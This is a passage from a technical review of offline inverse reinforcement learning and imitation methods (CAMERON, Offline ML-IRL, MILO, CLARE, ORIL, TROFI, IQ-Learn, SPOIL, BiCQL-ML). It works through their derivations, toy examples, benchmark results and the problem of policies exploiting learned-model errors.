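This supplies the positive examples. One is the logged next state s′ with an action drawn from π, weighted 1 − γ. The others are random logged pairs x, each weighted γw, where w is the classifier's current ratio C/(1 − C) for x starting from s′. The same random pairs, with weight 1, serve as negative examples. The loss that Jarboui and Perchet print omits the γ in front of w, but the weights don't add up without it. In the two-state example, "A, stay" makes up 58% of what the learner from the previous sections does after a visit to A, and 27.5% of the log. The ratio is 2.11, so the ideal classifier outputs 0.68.

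A classifier can score pairs but cannot produce them, so Jarboui and Perchet also train a generator that takes a state and outputs a future pair. They train a second classifier to distinguish the generator's outputs from logged pairs weighted by C/(1 − C), and they prove that the true distribution f is an equilibrium of this game. Training the two classifiers separately was unstable and slow, so they merged them into a single network. They call the combined procedure Idle.

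Each round of CAMERON has four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the model for five steps at a time, and update Idle for this policy.
2. Collect the discriminator's negative examples. One third are logged pairs, one third come from Idle, and one third come from five-step rollouts that start at logged states chosen with the classifier's weights.
3. Improve the policy under the current cost with COMBO, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm.
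4. Retrain the discriminator on the expert's pairs and the negative examples, and use its output as the new cost.

COMBO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, learns a value function from both logged and simulated transitions. It adds the penalty β(E_sim[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)]) to the usual loss, where E_sim and E_D are averages over simulated and logged state-action pairs. The penalty pushes values down on simulated pairs and up on logged ones, so the policy departs from the data only when the estimated value of doing so is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

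Jarboui and Perchet also adapted the matching target to the short rollouts. They compare pairs that the policy reaches in two stages, first moving to an intermediate state with discount 0.99 and then to a later pair with discount 0.9. The rollouts only have to cover the second stage, but the first five steps carry only 41% of that stage's weight.

Drawing a third of the negative examples from the log brings back part of the bias of a fixed discriminator. Suppose the policy in the two-state example already matches the expert and the simulated samples are perfect. The log-ratio reward for staying in A should then be zero, but with this mix it is 0.26. That is much closer to zero than the 1.19 from the log alone, but it still favours staying too often.

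#### How well it worked

To test Idle, Jarboui and Perchet took 20 policies from the training run of an online IRL algorithm. They fitted Idle to each policy using the same log, and collected real trajectories only to measure the error. During training, the maximum mean discrepancy between generated and real samples (the largest gap between their averages over a class of smooth functions) fell by a factor of 2 to 3. This drop is relative to an untrained generator, so it shows that Idle learns something about the policy's distribution, but not that its samples are accurate enough for a discriminator.

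They then compared full algorithms on three simulated robots, using expert demonstrations and a log that mixed random behaviour with that of a partly trained policy. On all three, CAMERON did better than two methods with fixed rewards, ORIL and time-guided rewards (TGR), which treats the first 50 steps of each demonstration as ordinary logged data. CAMERON also came close to COMBO trained on the true cost. When the log contained only random behaviour, ORIL was slightly ahead on two of the three robots, which Jarboui and Perchet attribute to Idle's poor estimates from such data. On Half-Cheetah, removing any of the three sources of negative examples hurt performance. Removing the logged pairs hurt least, which fits the fact that they don't adapt to the policy.

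The scores for every method come from the best policy of each run. Jarboui and Perchet picked CAMERON's best policy by testing it on 10 real trajectories at each of 1,500 iterations, which would be impossible in a truly offline setting.

### Offline ML-IRL: likelihood in place of a discriminator

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, do without a discriminator. Their method, Offline ML-IRL, first fits the model P̂ to the log and then solves a problem with two levels. The upper level chooses the reward parameters θ that make the expert's actions most likely:

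max_θ L(θ) = E_πE[Σ γ^t ln πθ(a_t | s_t)]

The lower level defines πθ as the best policy for that reward inside the model:

πθ = argmax_π E_{π,P̂}[Σ γ^t (rθ(s_t, a_t) + U(s_t, a_t) + H(π(· | s_t)))]

H is a bonus for randomness, and U is a negative term that grows in magnitude where the model is uncertain. The upper level is the behaviour cloning objective with discounting. Unlike in cloning, the policy must be optimal for some reward in the learned environment, and the logged transitions influence the policy through this restriction.

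To see why the method needs simulated trajectories, write Qθ and Vθ for the value functions of πθ in the model, including the penalty and the bonus. With this kind of bonus, ln πθ(a | s) = Qθ(s, a) − Vθ(s). Summed along the expert's trajectories, most of the values cancel, much as they did in ValueDICE, and the likelihood becomes

L(θ) = E_πE[Σ γ^t (rθ + U)] − E_0[Vθ(s)] + (γ / (1 − γ)) E_dE[Σ_{s′} (P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)) Vθ(s′)]

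Zeng and colleagues drop the last term because computing it requires knowing P. The gradient of the remaining terms is the maximum-entropy gradient, except that the policy's average is taken over trajectories simulated in P̂. In each round, the algorithm improves the policy a little, simulates a trajectory, and updates the reward function to raise the total reward of the expert's trajectory relative to that of the simulated one.

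The dropped term averages the model's error over dE, so only errors at state-action pairs the expert visits matter for the likelihood, and the log doesn't need to cover the whole environment. For finite problems, Zeng and colleagues prove that the fitted reward comes within ε of the best likelihood achievable with the same learned model and penalty, once the log has enough samples of every expert-visited pair. The number required grows as 1/ε². They also prove that the algorithm converges, and that it reaches a global optimum when the reward is linear in known features. The theorem guarantees good predictions of the expert's actions on the expert's states, but it doesn't guarantee how the policy performs after it leaves them.

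In the experiments, Zeng and colleagues gave each method 5,000 expert demonstrations and used logs of varying quality. "Medium" logs come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" logs add expert behaviour to that data. Cloning and ValueDICE used only the demonstrations, so their scores don't depend on the log.

| Task and log | Offline ML-IRL | Cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
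| Hopper, medium | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,512 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 12,175 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 12,175 |
| Walker2d, medium | 3,989 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 | 5,384 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 960 | 5,384 |

Offline ML-IRL was the best method on HalfCheetah and Walker2d with every log. On Hopper it was never the best, and with the medium log it did worse than cloning. The improvement from medium to medium-expert logs agrees with the theory, since the medium-expert log covers more of what the expert does.

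Zeng and colleagues also learned a reward from a medium-expert log, used it to label the transitions in another log, and ran offline reinforcement learning on the labeled data. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained by running the whole method on the second log. The reward therefore seems useful on data other than the log it was learned from, although both logs came from the same environment.

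### Where to put the pessimism

A policy may earn a high score in a learned model simply because the model is wrong. All of these methods therefore discourage the policy from going where the model is unreliable, though at different points.

#### MILO penalises the policy

Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, introduced MILO, which solves

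min_π max_f { E_{π,P̂}[f(s, a) + b(s, a)] − E_dE[f(s, a)] }

The function f serves as the discriminator and acts as a cost. The penalty b is large where the log contains little data. In practice, Chang and colleagues train several neural networks on the same log from different random starting points, and set b to the largest disagreement between their predictions. The networks should agree where data are plentiful, but little constrains them to agree elsewhere.

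The penalty does not involve f, so it leaves the choice of discriminator alone and only steers the policy. The argument for it has three steps:

1. If b is large enough to cover the model's error, a policy's simulated cost plus its penalty is at least its true cost.
2. MILO picks the policy with the lowest penalised cost relative to the expert's, so a policy cannot win by exploiting the model's errors.
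3. The expert's own penalty is small if the log covers the expert's behaviour, so the expert's policy remains an attractive choice.

For a task of H steps, the resulting bound on the excess cost has two parts. The first is 8H² times the average model uncertainty on the expert's pairs, and it shrinks as the log grows. The second comes from the limited number of demonstrations and grows linearly with H, whereas the comparable bound for cloning grows with H².

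Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five MuJoCo tasks, using a million logged transitions from policies that achieved 25% to 66% of the expert's score. MILO came close to the expert on three tasks and beat cloning and ValueDICE on all five. For demonstrations, they used scattered state-action pairs (100 on the humanoid), because cloning already works on these tasks from a single full trajectory. The comparison therefore favours methods that can use a log. Removing the penalty generally made MILO less stable and lowered its final scores. On HalfCheetah, MILO fell from 96% of the expert's score to 1% when the logging policy's score dropped from about half the expert's to about a quarter, but the same change hardly affected MILO on Ant.

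#### CLARE changes what the reward is fitted to

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, build the caution into the reward. A naive combination of maximum-entropy IRL and a learned model raises the reward on expert pairs and lowers it on simulated ones. CLARE adds a weight β(s, a) for every logged pair, and minimises

E_{π,P̂}[r(s, a)] − E_dE[r(s, a)] − E_D[β(s, a) r(s, a)]

plus a penalty on large rewards. (The general form also rescales the first term, but the rescaling drops out with the weights below.) This has the same effect as replacing the expert's distribution dE by the target dE + β dD.

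To choose β, Yue, Wang and colleagues bound the gap between the policy and the expert. Their bound adds up the model's error along the policy's simulated path, the distance between that path and the demonstrations, and the sampling error in the demonstrations. The model's error is multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 198 at γ = 0.99. Moving a small share of the policy's time away from an expert pair adds at most twice that share to the distance. The move therefore lowers the bound if the model is more accurate elsewhere by about 0.01 in total variation, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1.

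The practical version of CLARE uses a threshold u on the model's uncertainty. Expert pairs above the threshold get a negative β that exactly cancels their contribution, and CLARE spreads their mass evenly over all logged pairs below it. Suppose there are 100 expert pairs and 900 others, 20 of the expert pairs are above the threshold, and 500 of the 1,000 pairs are below it. CLARE then moves 20% of the target's mass to those 500 pairs. Of these, 420 are not expert pairs, so they receive 16.8% of the target's mass because the model predicts them well, regardless of whether the behaviour is good.

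This explains why two sets of results disagree sharply. Yue, Wang and colleagues report that, with 5,000 expert and 5,000 medium transitions, CLARE scored 4,889 on Half-Cheetah, about twice as much as cloning. In the table above, it scored 841 or less on the same task. Zeng and colleagues point out that their logs were much larger than their sets of demonstrations, so CLARE mostly matched the log. A model is also likely to be most accurate where the logging policy spent its time, and when the log is poor, CLARE puts the extra mass there.

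Yue, Wang and colleagues also tested a baseline, MOMAX, that ran COMBO inside ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. Its best score on any of 12 datasets was 114, while CLARE's scores ranged from 1,114 to 4,991. Making only the policy step pessimistic was not enough in that implementation. CAMERON also uses COMBO for the policy step and did well, but it gives its discriminator logged pairs and Idle samples too, and Jarboui and Perchet kept the best policy from each run.

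#### Comparing the choices

| Method | Sign that the model is unreliable | What the method changes |
|---|---|---|
| CAMERON | The pair comes from a simulated run | The value function |
| Offline ML-IRL | The highest noise level that any network in a group predicts | The policy's reward, through a separate penalty |
| MILO | Disagreement between networks | The policy's cost, through a separate penalty |
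| CLARE | The highest noise level that any network in a group predicts | The target for fitting the reward |

If an action leads to one of two places at random, the predicted noise stays high however often the action appears in the log, but the networks' disagreement should shrink as it appears more often. The experiments hardly test this difference because MuJoCo's transitions are deterministic.

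The choice also affects how the learned reward can be used later. CLARE's reward itself steers a policy away from gaps in the log. Yue, Wang and colleagues found that training on it in the real environment was more stable than training on the true reward, but it will still steer a policy away from the old gaps after someone collects better data. Offline ML-IRL keeps its penalty separate, so a user can remove it, but the reward was fitted with the penalty in place. If the expert often crosses a bridge that rarely appears in the log, the learned reward for the bridge has to be high enough to outweigh the penalty, and it will be too high once the penalty is removed.

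### The main objection: model exploitation

Model exploitation occurs when a policy scores well in a learned model by making use of the model's errors. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that takes a shortcut through a wall in a simulated maze. Like value errors on unseen actions, these errors persist offline because the agent never collects the data that would correct its model (*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, 2025).

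In imitation, the dangerous model errors are those that make a bad policy look like the expert. If an error puts the policy in a bizarre state, the discriminator can distinguish that state from the expert's and penalise it. But suppose a model of the toy road, fitted to expert driving alone, predicts that a car returns to the road one step after a swerve. The policy that swerves 1% of the time then spends 99% of its simulated time on the road, compared with about half in reality, so the discriminator can barely distinguish it from the expert.

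A more accurate model doesn't fully solve the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a learned model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. It proves that, in finite problems with a sufficiently rich set of policies, every learned model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or either the model or the real environment gives them all the same value. The proof uses small changes to a policy. If, for some policy, the changes that improve it in the model differ from those that improve it in the real environment, then some change raises its value in one and lowers it in the other. Otherwise, the model and the real environment rank all policies the same way.

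The theorem includes even tiny reversals, so their possible size matters. Let δ be the model's largest error at any state-action pair, in total variation, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The paper shows that no reversal can be larger than δ/(1 − γ)². With δ = 0.001, the limit is 0.1 at γ = 0.9, or 1% of the highest possible total reward. At γ = 0.99 it is 10, or 10% of the highest total. This supports CAMERON's use of short rollouts with a discount of 0.9. Offline, however, δ may be close to 1 because of errors at pairs outside the log, which would make the guarantee useless unless something keeps the policy away from those pairs.

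Pessimism is the usual way to do that, and MILO's results without its penalty suggest that it helps. Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that it also prevents a policy from generalising beyond the data, which was the reason for learning a model in the first place. They propose to repair the model by showing people two simulated trajectories and asking which is more physically plausible. The answers train the model directly:

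P(person prefers σ0 to σ1) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ1) − ℓ(σ0)))

Here ℓ(σ) is the log-probability of trajectory σ under the model. Their method, RENEW, starts more of the simulated trajectories in states where several networks disagree. On 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the starting states were chosen uniformly. However, the answers came from a program with access to the true transitions, not from people. A model learned from scratch needed about a million answers to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty but did not train policies in the repaired models to see whether exploitation stopped.

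### Estimating the reward and the dynamics together

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, question the practice of fitting the model first and the reward second. An expert's choices depend on what the expert thinks will happen, so they carry information about the dynamics too. Wei and colleagues fit both at once by maximising

E_D[ln π(a | s; θ) + λ ln P̂θ(s′ | s, a)]

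where D contains expert demonstrations, θ includes the parameters of both the reward and the dynamics, and π is the best policy for that reward in those dynamics. P̂θ describes the environment as the expert understands it. The number λ expresses how accurate we think that understanding is.

Without the second term, the data could not separate preferences from beliefs. A commuter who always takes the ferry may enjoy it or wrongly believe that it is faster. Either raising the ferry's reward or shortening its predicted journey makes the choice more likely. A large λ keeps the learned dynamics close to the recorded transitions, so the reward must account for whatever behavior the dynamics don't.

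A large λ also produces pessimism without a separate penalty. The likelihood then reduces approximately to the expert's real total reward minus the learner's value in the model, and the method maximises this difference over both the dynamics and the reward. This pushes the model towards dynamics in which the learner does badly. The recorded transitions prevent such distortion where there are data, so the model changes elsewhere. In the toy road example, it would tend to put a ditch beside the road even if no demonstration had reached one.

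Wei and colleagues report better results than earlier offline IRL methods on MuJoCo. Their performance bound multiplies the error in predicting the expert's actions by 1/(1 − γ), and the square root of the model's error by a factor that grows as 1/(1 − γ)². Model accuracy therefore matters more as the horizon gets longer. The bound also assumes that the learner never visits a state-action pair vastly more often than the expert does, so it does not cover a learner that swerves and then drifts into states the expert rarely visits.

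### Imitation in larger world models

Recent work applies the same idea to camera images. Predicting every pixel would be wasteful, so these systems compress each observation into a short vector, called a latent state, and predict the next latent state. Kotb, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *DreamFormer*, trained such a model for a robot arm on recordings of people moving the arm freely, without any reward. They then trained a policy entirely inside the model to follow instructions in everyday language, such as to open a drawer.

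DreamFormer has no discriminator. It encodes an expert trajectory as latent states sE, starts the policy from one of them, and rewards each simulated latent state sπ for its similarity to the expert's state at the same time step:

r = (sE · sπ) / max(‖sE‖, ‖sπ‖)²

The reward is 1 when the two vectors are equal, and falls if they differ in direction or length. This formula comes from an earlier method, DITTO. The reward doesn't require the expert's actions, and the policy has to deal with the results of its own simulated mistakes.

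On CALVIN, a benchmark where an arm carries out chains of five instructions, DreamFormer completed an average of 2.52 tasks per chain, compared with 2.34 for LUMOS, an earlier method that also trains in a learned model. In a setting absent from its training data, DreamFormer averaged 1.30, compared with 0.67 for HULC, a cloned policy. This is evidence that learned dynamics can transfer better than a cloned policy. But Kotb and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest systems on CALVIN all use behaviour cloning, often with large pretrained networks. DreamFormer's reward also measures closeness to a particular recording, so it does not provide a reward function for a new goal.

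*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about transfer when the goal is already known. In its comparison, planning with a latent model generalised best to new layouts and worked well with poor logs. But it was about 100 times slower at test time than model-free methods, and its prediction errors accumulated.

Another objection to this approach is its complexity. *BiCQL-ML* argues that Offline ML-IRL's world model and repeated policy evaluation make the method less stable and harder to scale. According to *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), earlier methods with guarantees on the recovered reward had to learn a transition model explicitly. Both papers propose ways to fit a reward without one.

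## The third view: fit a reward without the policy's distribution

Reweighting and simulation both estimate dπ, which causes most of their problems. Other methods use an objective that does not contain dπ. They fit the reward by comparing things that stay fixed during training, such as expert states with logged states, good trajectories with bad ones, or the expert's actions with alternative actions in the same state. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm can then optimise the fitted reward.

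Fitting the reward without the policy's distribution removes the hardest estimation problem, but it also removes a correction. In adversarial imitation, the reward for an action falls when the policy takes it too often. A reward fitted independently of the policy cannot adjust this way, so something else has to keep the policy from overusing an action.

### Labelling the log once

ORIL (offline reinforced imitation learning) is the simplest method of this kind. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, trained a reward model R(s), with outputs between 0 and 1, to tell expert states from logged ones. They labelled every transition with its output and ran offline reinforcement learning on the labelled data. The usual classification loss for R is

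E_dE[−ln R(s)] + E_D[−ln(1 − R(s))]

This loss treats every logged state as a failure, although a mixed log also contains some successful behaviour. Positive-unlabelled learning corrects for that. It assumes that a share η of the log is distributed like the expert's data and that the rest consists of failures, with distribution dF:

dD(s) = η dE(s) + (1 − η) dF(s)

Nobody has marked the failures, but (1 − η) dF equals dD − η dE, so the learner can compute averages over them from the two datasets it has. The loss for separating successes from failures becomes

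η E_dE[−ln R(s)] + E_D[−ln(1 − R(s))] − η E_dE[−ln(1 − R(s))]

The last term cancels the penalty that the middle term puts on successful states in the log. Setting the derivative to zero gives R = η dE/dD, the probability that a logged state belongs to the successful part. In the two-state example with η = 0.5, R is 0.87 in A and 0.05 in B, compared with 0.63 and 0.09 under the ordinary loss.

Exact fits to the two losses rank the states in the same order, so the correction changes only the size of the differences. The correction also depends on η. If η is too high, η dE can exceed dD at some states, and the loss then falls without limit as R approaches 1 there. Żołna and colleagues used 0.5 throughout, even on tasks where they counted only the top 20% of episodes as successes. They also relied on other safeguards, such as randomly altering the input images and training the reward model on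 only half of the log.

They tested ORIL on a simulated robot arm that moves blocks, with 8,000 episodes per task and a few hundred of the successful ones set aside as demonstrations. The average returns on two of the four tasks were:

| Method | Slide | Stack Banana |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Cloning all the data | 103 | 210 |
| Reward of 1 for expert states, 0 for logged states | 58 | 208 |
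| ORIL with the ordinary loss | 173 | 232 |
| ORIL with the positive-unlabelled loss | 214 | 257 |
| Offline reinforcement learning with the true reward | 312 | 300 |

The positive-unlabelled loss helped on both tasks. ORIL was also more robust to bad data than cloning was. When Żołna and colleagues doubled the log for a walking task with episodes from poor policies, ORIL's score hardly changed (829 to 836), while the score from cloning all the data fell from 396 to 248.

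An off-policy version of GAIL ended with returns close to zero on the same fixed data. ORIL differs mainly in its policy step, critic-regularised regression, which clones a logged action only if the learned value function assigns it a higher value than the policy's own choice. A fixed discriminator rewards a policy for leaving the log, but a policy that copies only logged actions cannot move far from it. This restriction is a rough substitute for the exact KL penalty and does not guarantee that the policy stops at the expert's behaviour.

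#### Distances and rankings

Optimal-transport rewards (OTR), which Yicheng Luo and colleagues introduced in 2023, replace the classifier with a distance. Optimal transport pairs the states of a logged trajectory with the states of a demonstration so that the total distance between paired states is as small as possible. The reward for each logged state is minus its share of that total.

*TROFI* uses rankings instead of demonstrations. It models the probability that trajectory τ2 ranks above τ1 as

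exp R(τ2) / (exp R(τ1) + exp R(τ2))

where R(τ) is the sum of a learned reward r(s) over the trajectory's states. Training makes the given rankings as probable as possible, using short segments of the trajectories. The reward then labels the whole log for TD3+BC, an offline algorithm that maximises estimated value while staying close to the logged actions. Rankings contain information that demonstrations lack, because they show which changes in behaviour are improvements.

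*TROFI* reports results on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. The table gives average scores for three simulated robots, scaled as in the DILO comparison:

| Method | Nine logs of mixed or medium quality | Three expert logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the whole log | 34.4 | 90.9 |
| TD3+BC with a constant reward | 35.1 | 40.0 |
| ORIL | 73.5 | 48.2 |
| OTR (scores from its own paper) | 72.9 | not tested |
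| *TROFI* | 77.7 | 105.9 |
| TD3+BC with the true reward | 75.0 | 105.6 |

*TROFI*'s lead on the mixed logs is less secure than it looks, because its score for each dataset is the best result from ranking 5%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the trajectories. With the same percentage for all nine logs, its average is between 72.1 and 74.6, about level with ORIL and OTR. The rankings also came from the true returns rather than from people, although randomly moving 20% of the trajectories in one ranking lowered the score only from 92.5 to 90.0.

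The difference is clearer on the expert logs, where ORIL scored 31.7 on Hopper and cloning scored 111.5. A discriminator can't tell logged data from expert data when dD equals dE. Rankings avoid this problem as long as some trajectories are better than others.

However, a high score does not show that the learned reward is correct. On the medium Hopper log, *TROFI* scored 80.3, while training with the true reward scored 59.3. *TROFI* attributes such results to the value function, which fitted the learned reward better than the true one. On another log, rescaling the true reward improved the policy. On Adroit, a set of tasks with a simulated hand, cloning scored 706.6 in total, *TROFI* 128.4 and training with the true reward 124.0. The policy step failed there even with the correct reward, so these scores are weak evidence about the learned reward.

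#### Trajectory embeddings

Ratios give little guidance when the log hardly overlaps with the expert's data, because dE/dD is then close to zero almost everywhere. Qu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, use a distance that still varies in such regions. Their method, TGE, works as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model, which learns to remove artificial noise from data, on segments of the logged trajectories.
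2. Use part of its network to turn each segment of states into a vector z, called an embedding.
3. Find the m expert segments whose embeddings zE are closest to z.
4. Set the reward to the average of −ln(1 + ‖z − zE‖/σ) over those m neighbours, where σ sets the scale.

A segment far from all expert behaviour still gets a higher reward than one even further away. Qu and colleagues compared this reward with a uniform one, using the same offline algorithm and a single expert trajectory without actions:

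| Log and reward | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium quality, uniform | 60.0 | 42.8 | 76.4 | 92.7 |
| Medium quality, TGE | 67.9 | 48.0 | 84.6 | 124.1 |
| Random plus 30 expert trajectories, uniform | 35.4 | 2.3 | 68.2 | 37.8 |
| Random plus 30 expert trajectories, TGE | 88.9 | 89.7 | 105.5 | 111.5 |

TGE's reward makes a large difference when the log is mostly random, because the learner has to find the few good trajectories. On the medium logs, most of the performance comes from the offline algorithm. With a uniform reward, which contains no information about the expert, that algorithm outscored the reweighting method DILO on all four tasks. On one simulated-hand task, opening a door from a log of cloned behaviour, TGE scored 11.2 and DILO scored 100.9. Qu and colleagues suggest that the embedding may reflect the stage of a task more than success at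 it, so a failed attempt to turn the handle can look much like a successful one.

There is a more basic problem with the objective. TGE's reward approximates ln dE, and its average under the policy is

E_π[ln dE] = −KL(dπ‖dE) − H(dπ)

where H(dπ) is the entropy of the policy's occupancy, a measure of how spread out it is. The first term asks for a match with the expert, but the second favours a policy that concentrates on a few common situations. In the two-state example, always staying in A earns an average of −0.10 under the exact reward ln dE, and the expert's own policy earns −0.39. Comparing the expert with the current policy would expose this, because the trips to B would be missing from the policy's data.

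### Learning a value function and reading off the reward

IQ-Learn, by Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, starts from the maximum-entropy model, where the expert chooses actions with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = ln Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

A single function Q therefore fixes the policy. It also fixes the reward, by rearranging the Bellman recursion:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

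Garg and colleagues call this the inverse soft Bellman operator. IQ-Learn searches over Q and computes r at the end, instead of starting with r and finding Q as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

As in ValueDICE, the change of variables reduces the average over dπ to a value at the start, and the maximum-entropy objective becomes

max_Q { E_dE[φ(r(s, a))] − (1 − γ) E_0[V(s)] }

Here r stands for the expression in Q above, and φ determines how the distance between the expert and the policy is measured. For example, φ(r) = r − αr² penalises large rewards and corresponds to the χ² divergence. The objective is concave in Q, so the method does not train a discriminator against a policy.

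For offline use, the flow equation for the expert's occupancy turns the last term into E_dE[V(s) − γV(s′)], which needs only expert transitions. Substituting this and collecting terms with the χ² choice of φ gives

E_dE[ln π(a | s)] − α E_dE[r(s, a)²]

The first part is the objective of behaviour cloning. Offline IQ-Learn differs from cloning only in the second part, which keeps Q(s, a) close to the discounted value of the next state. This links the values along a demonstration, whereas cloning treats each state separately. Garg and colleagues list a form of regularised cloning among the special cases of their method. They report that IQ-Learn outperformed earlier offline methods with a single demonstration and that its rewards correlated strongly with the true ones.

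The penalty also has to determine the reward. Kang (2026) points out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the main terms do not change when any function of the state is added to Q. In the two-state example, Q = ln πE gives a reward of −3.0 for moving from A to B. Adding 10 to both values of Q in A raises that reward to 7.0 without changing the policy. The penalty is lower for smaller rewards, but that is not evidence about what the expert wants.

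When transitions are random, IQ-Learn's penalty is biased because it squares a reward computed from a single next state. The penalty therefore discourages differences in value between possible next states, even when those differences are real. DualDICE avoids this bias by using a second network.

#### SPOIL: assumptions about the environment instead of the expert

IQ-Learn came without a bound on how well its policy performs from finite offline data. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, prove one for a related algorithm, SPOIL (saddle-point offline imitation learning). They rely on the performance-difference lemma, which states that the gap between the expert's and the learner's average reward is

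E_dE[Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)]

This is the learner's own estimate of how much better the expert's actions are, averaged over the expert's states. On the toy road, suppose each step that begins on the road earns a reward of 1. For the policy that swerves 1% of the time, staying on the road is worth 50.75 and swerving is worth 1. The gap is 0.01 × 49.75 ≈ 0.50. This correctly measures the reward lost in the ditch, even though the average covers only road states.

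The difficulty has moved into Qπ, which depends on the unknown reward and on what happens in the ditch. SPOIL takes the worst case over a class of possible value functions:

1. Choose the Q in the class that makes the expert's actions look best relative to the policy's.
2. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(ηQ(s, a)), where η is now a step size, and rescale.
3. Repeat, then return one of the policies at random.

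The guarantee requires the class to contain the value function of every policy. If those functions are linear in d known features, the number of expert pairs needed for a gap of ε grows as d/((1 − γ)²ε²), up to logarithmic factors. For general classes, it grows as 1/ε⁴. Unlike the usual guarantees for cloning, neither result assumes anything about the expert's policy. But the assumption about value functions covers states the expert never visits, so nobody can check it from demonstrations.

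Moulin and colleagues tested the difference in a random environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only seven features. SPOIL did well with both a simple expert and a neural-network expert, while cloning did much worse with the latter. They acknowledge that cloning should do better when the environment is complicated and the expert is simple. On three standard control tasks, SPOIL performed about as well as IQ-Learn and better than cloning, although the comparison used the best policy each algorithm found during training.

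SPOIL does not recover a reward. The inverse Bellman formula requires next states, which SPOIL's data need not include. Its Q is the function that scores the expert's actions furthest above the current policy's. When the policy matches the expert, every Q gives a gap of zero, much as GAIL's discriminator ends at 0.5.

### Maximising likelihood with a conservative value function

*BiCQL-ML* also makes the expert's actions likely under a policy derived from Q, but it uses a larger log to estimate Q and keeps a separate reward network rθ. For the value function it uses conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020. CQL adds a penalty to the usual Bellman error:

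½ E_D[(Q(s, a) − rθ(s, a) − γV(s′))²] + α E_D[V(s) − Q(s, a)]

Like COMBO's penalty, this penalty raises the values of logged actions, but it lowers the values of all actions in logged states, most strongly those with the highest current estimates. It equals α times the negative log-likelihood of the logged actions, so it pulls the policy towards whatever actions the log contains.

#### The vanishing gradient

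*BiCQL-ML* alternates between fitting Q for the current reward and updating the reward to make the expert's actions more likely. The log-likelihood of an expert action is Q(s, a) − V(s). The paper acknowledges that if Q stays fixed during the second step, the reward parameters θ do not appear in this expression, so its gradient with respect to θ is zero.

The likelihood depends on the reward through Q. Without the CQL penalty, differentiating through Q gives the maximum-entropy gradient, including its average over the policy's own trajectories. Holding Q fixed avoids that average but also removes the learning signal.

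*BiCQL-ML* instead uses a regression that moves rθ(s, a) towards Q(s, a) − γV(s′). The paper calls this target a soft advantage, but it is IQ-Learn's inverse Bellman formula. If Q exactly solves the Bellman equation for the current reward, the formula returns that same reward, so neither the expert's data nor the likelihood has any effect.

Only the CQL penalty can move the reward. In a finite problem, setting the derivative of the CQL loss to zero gives

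Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)] = rθ(s, a) + α(1 − π(a | s)/πD(a | s))

where πD is the policy that produced the log. The reward for an action therefore rises if the log contains it more often than the current policy would choose it, and falls otherwise. It stops changing when π equals πD. If the log contains only expert demonstrations, that is the right target, and the method amounts to cloning with a reward attached. With a mixed log, the target is the log's average behaviour. In the two-state example, the process would settle on a reward under which flipping a coin is optimal.

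The published algorithm applies the regression only to expert pairs, while the formula in the main text averages over the whole log. Even when restricted to expert pairs, the update can still move the reward in the wrong direction. Suppose the log contains the expert's action 10% of the time in some state and the current policy chooses it 50% of the time. The regression target is then 4α below the current reward, so the reward for the expert's action goes down. Real training will not follow these formulas exactly, because neural networks share parameters between states, but the formulas contain no mechanism that would favour the expert over the rest of the log.

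#### The theorems and the experiments

The convergence theorem in *BiCQL-ML* assumes that a full round of updates brings any two rewards closer together. Without the CQL penalty, each round returns the reward it started from, so the distance between two rewards does not shrink. The theorem also describes a reward step that maximises the likelihood for a fixed Q, but that likelihood does not depend on the reward, so every reward maximises it.

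The optimality theorem states that the expert earns the highest possible return under the learned reward. Its proof sets the likelihood gradient to zero for one observed action and concludes that the policy must choose that action with probability 1. This conflicts with the paper's assumption that the expert chooses every action with some probability. If the expert turns left 70% of the time and right 30%, the average gradient is zero when the policy does the same. The Q-value is then higher for left, so always turning left would earn more. A weaker claim is defensible, that a correct maximum-likelihood fit makes the expert optimal when the return includes the bonus for randomness.

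*BiCQL-ML* nevertheless reports outperforming cloning, DAC and ValueDICE on three of four MuJoCo tasks with one expert trajectory. ValueDICE was slightly ahead on the fourth, HalfCheetah. But soft actor-critic, an online algorithm, trained the scored policies on the learned reward in the simulator, which cloning had no access to. The results suggest that the reward can guide an online learner, but they don't test whether the method produces a good policy offline.

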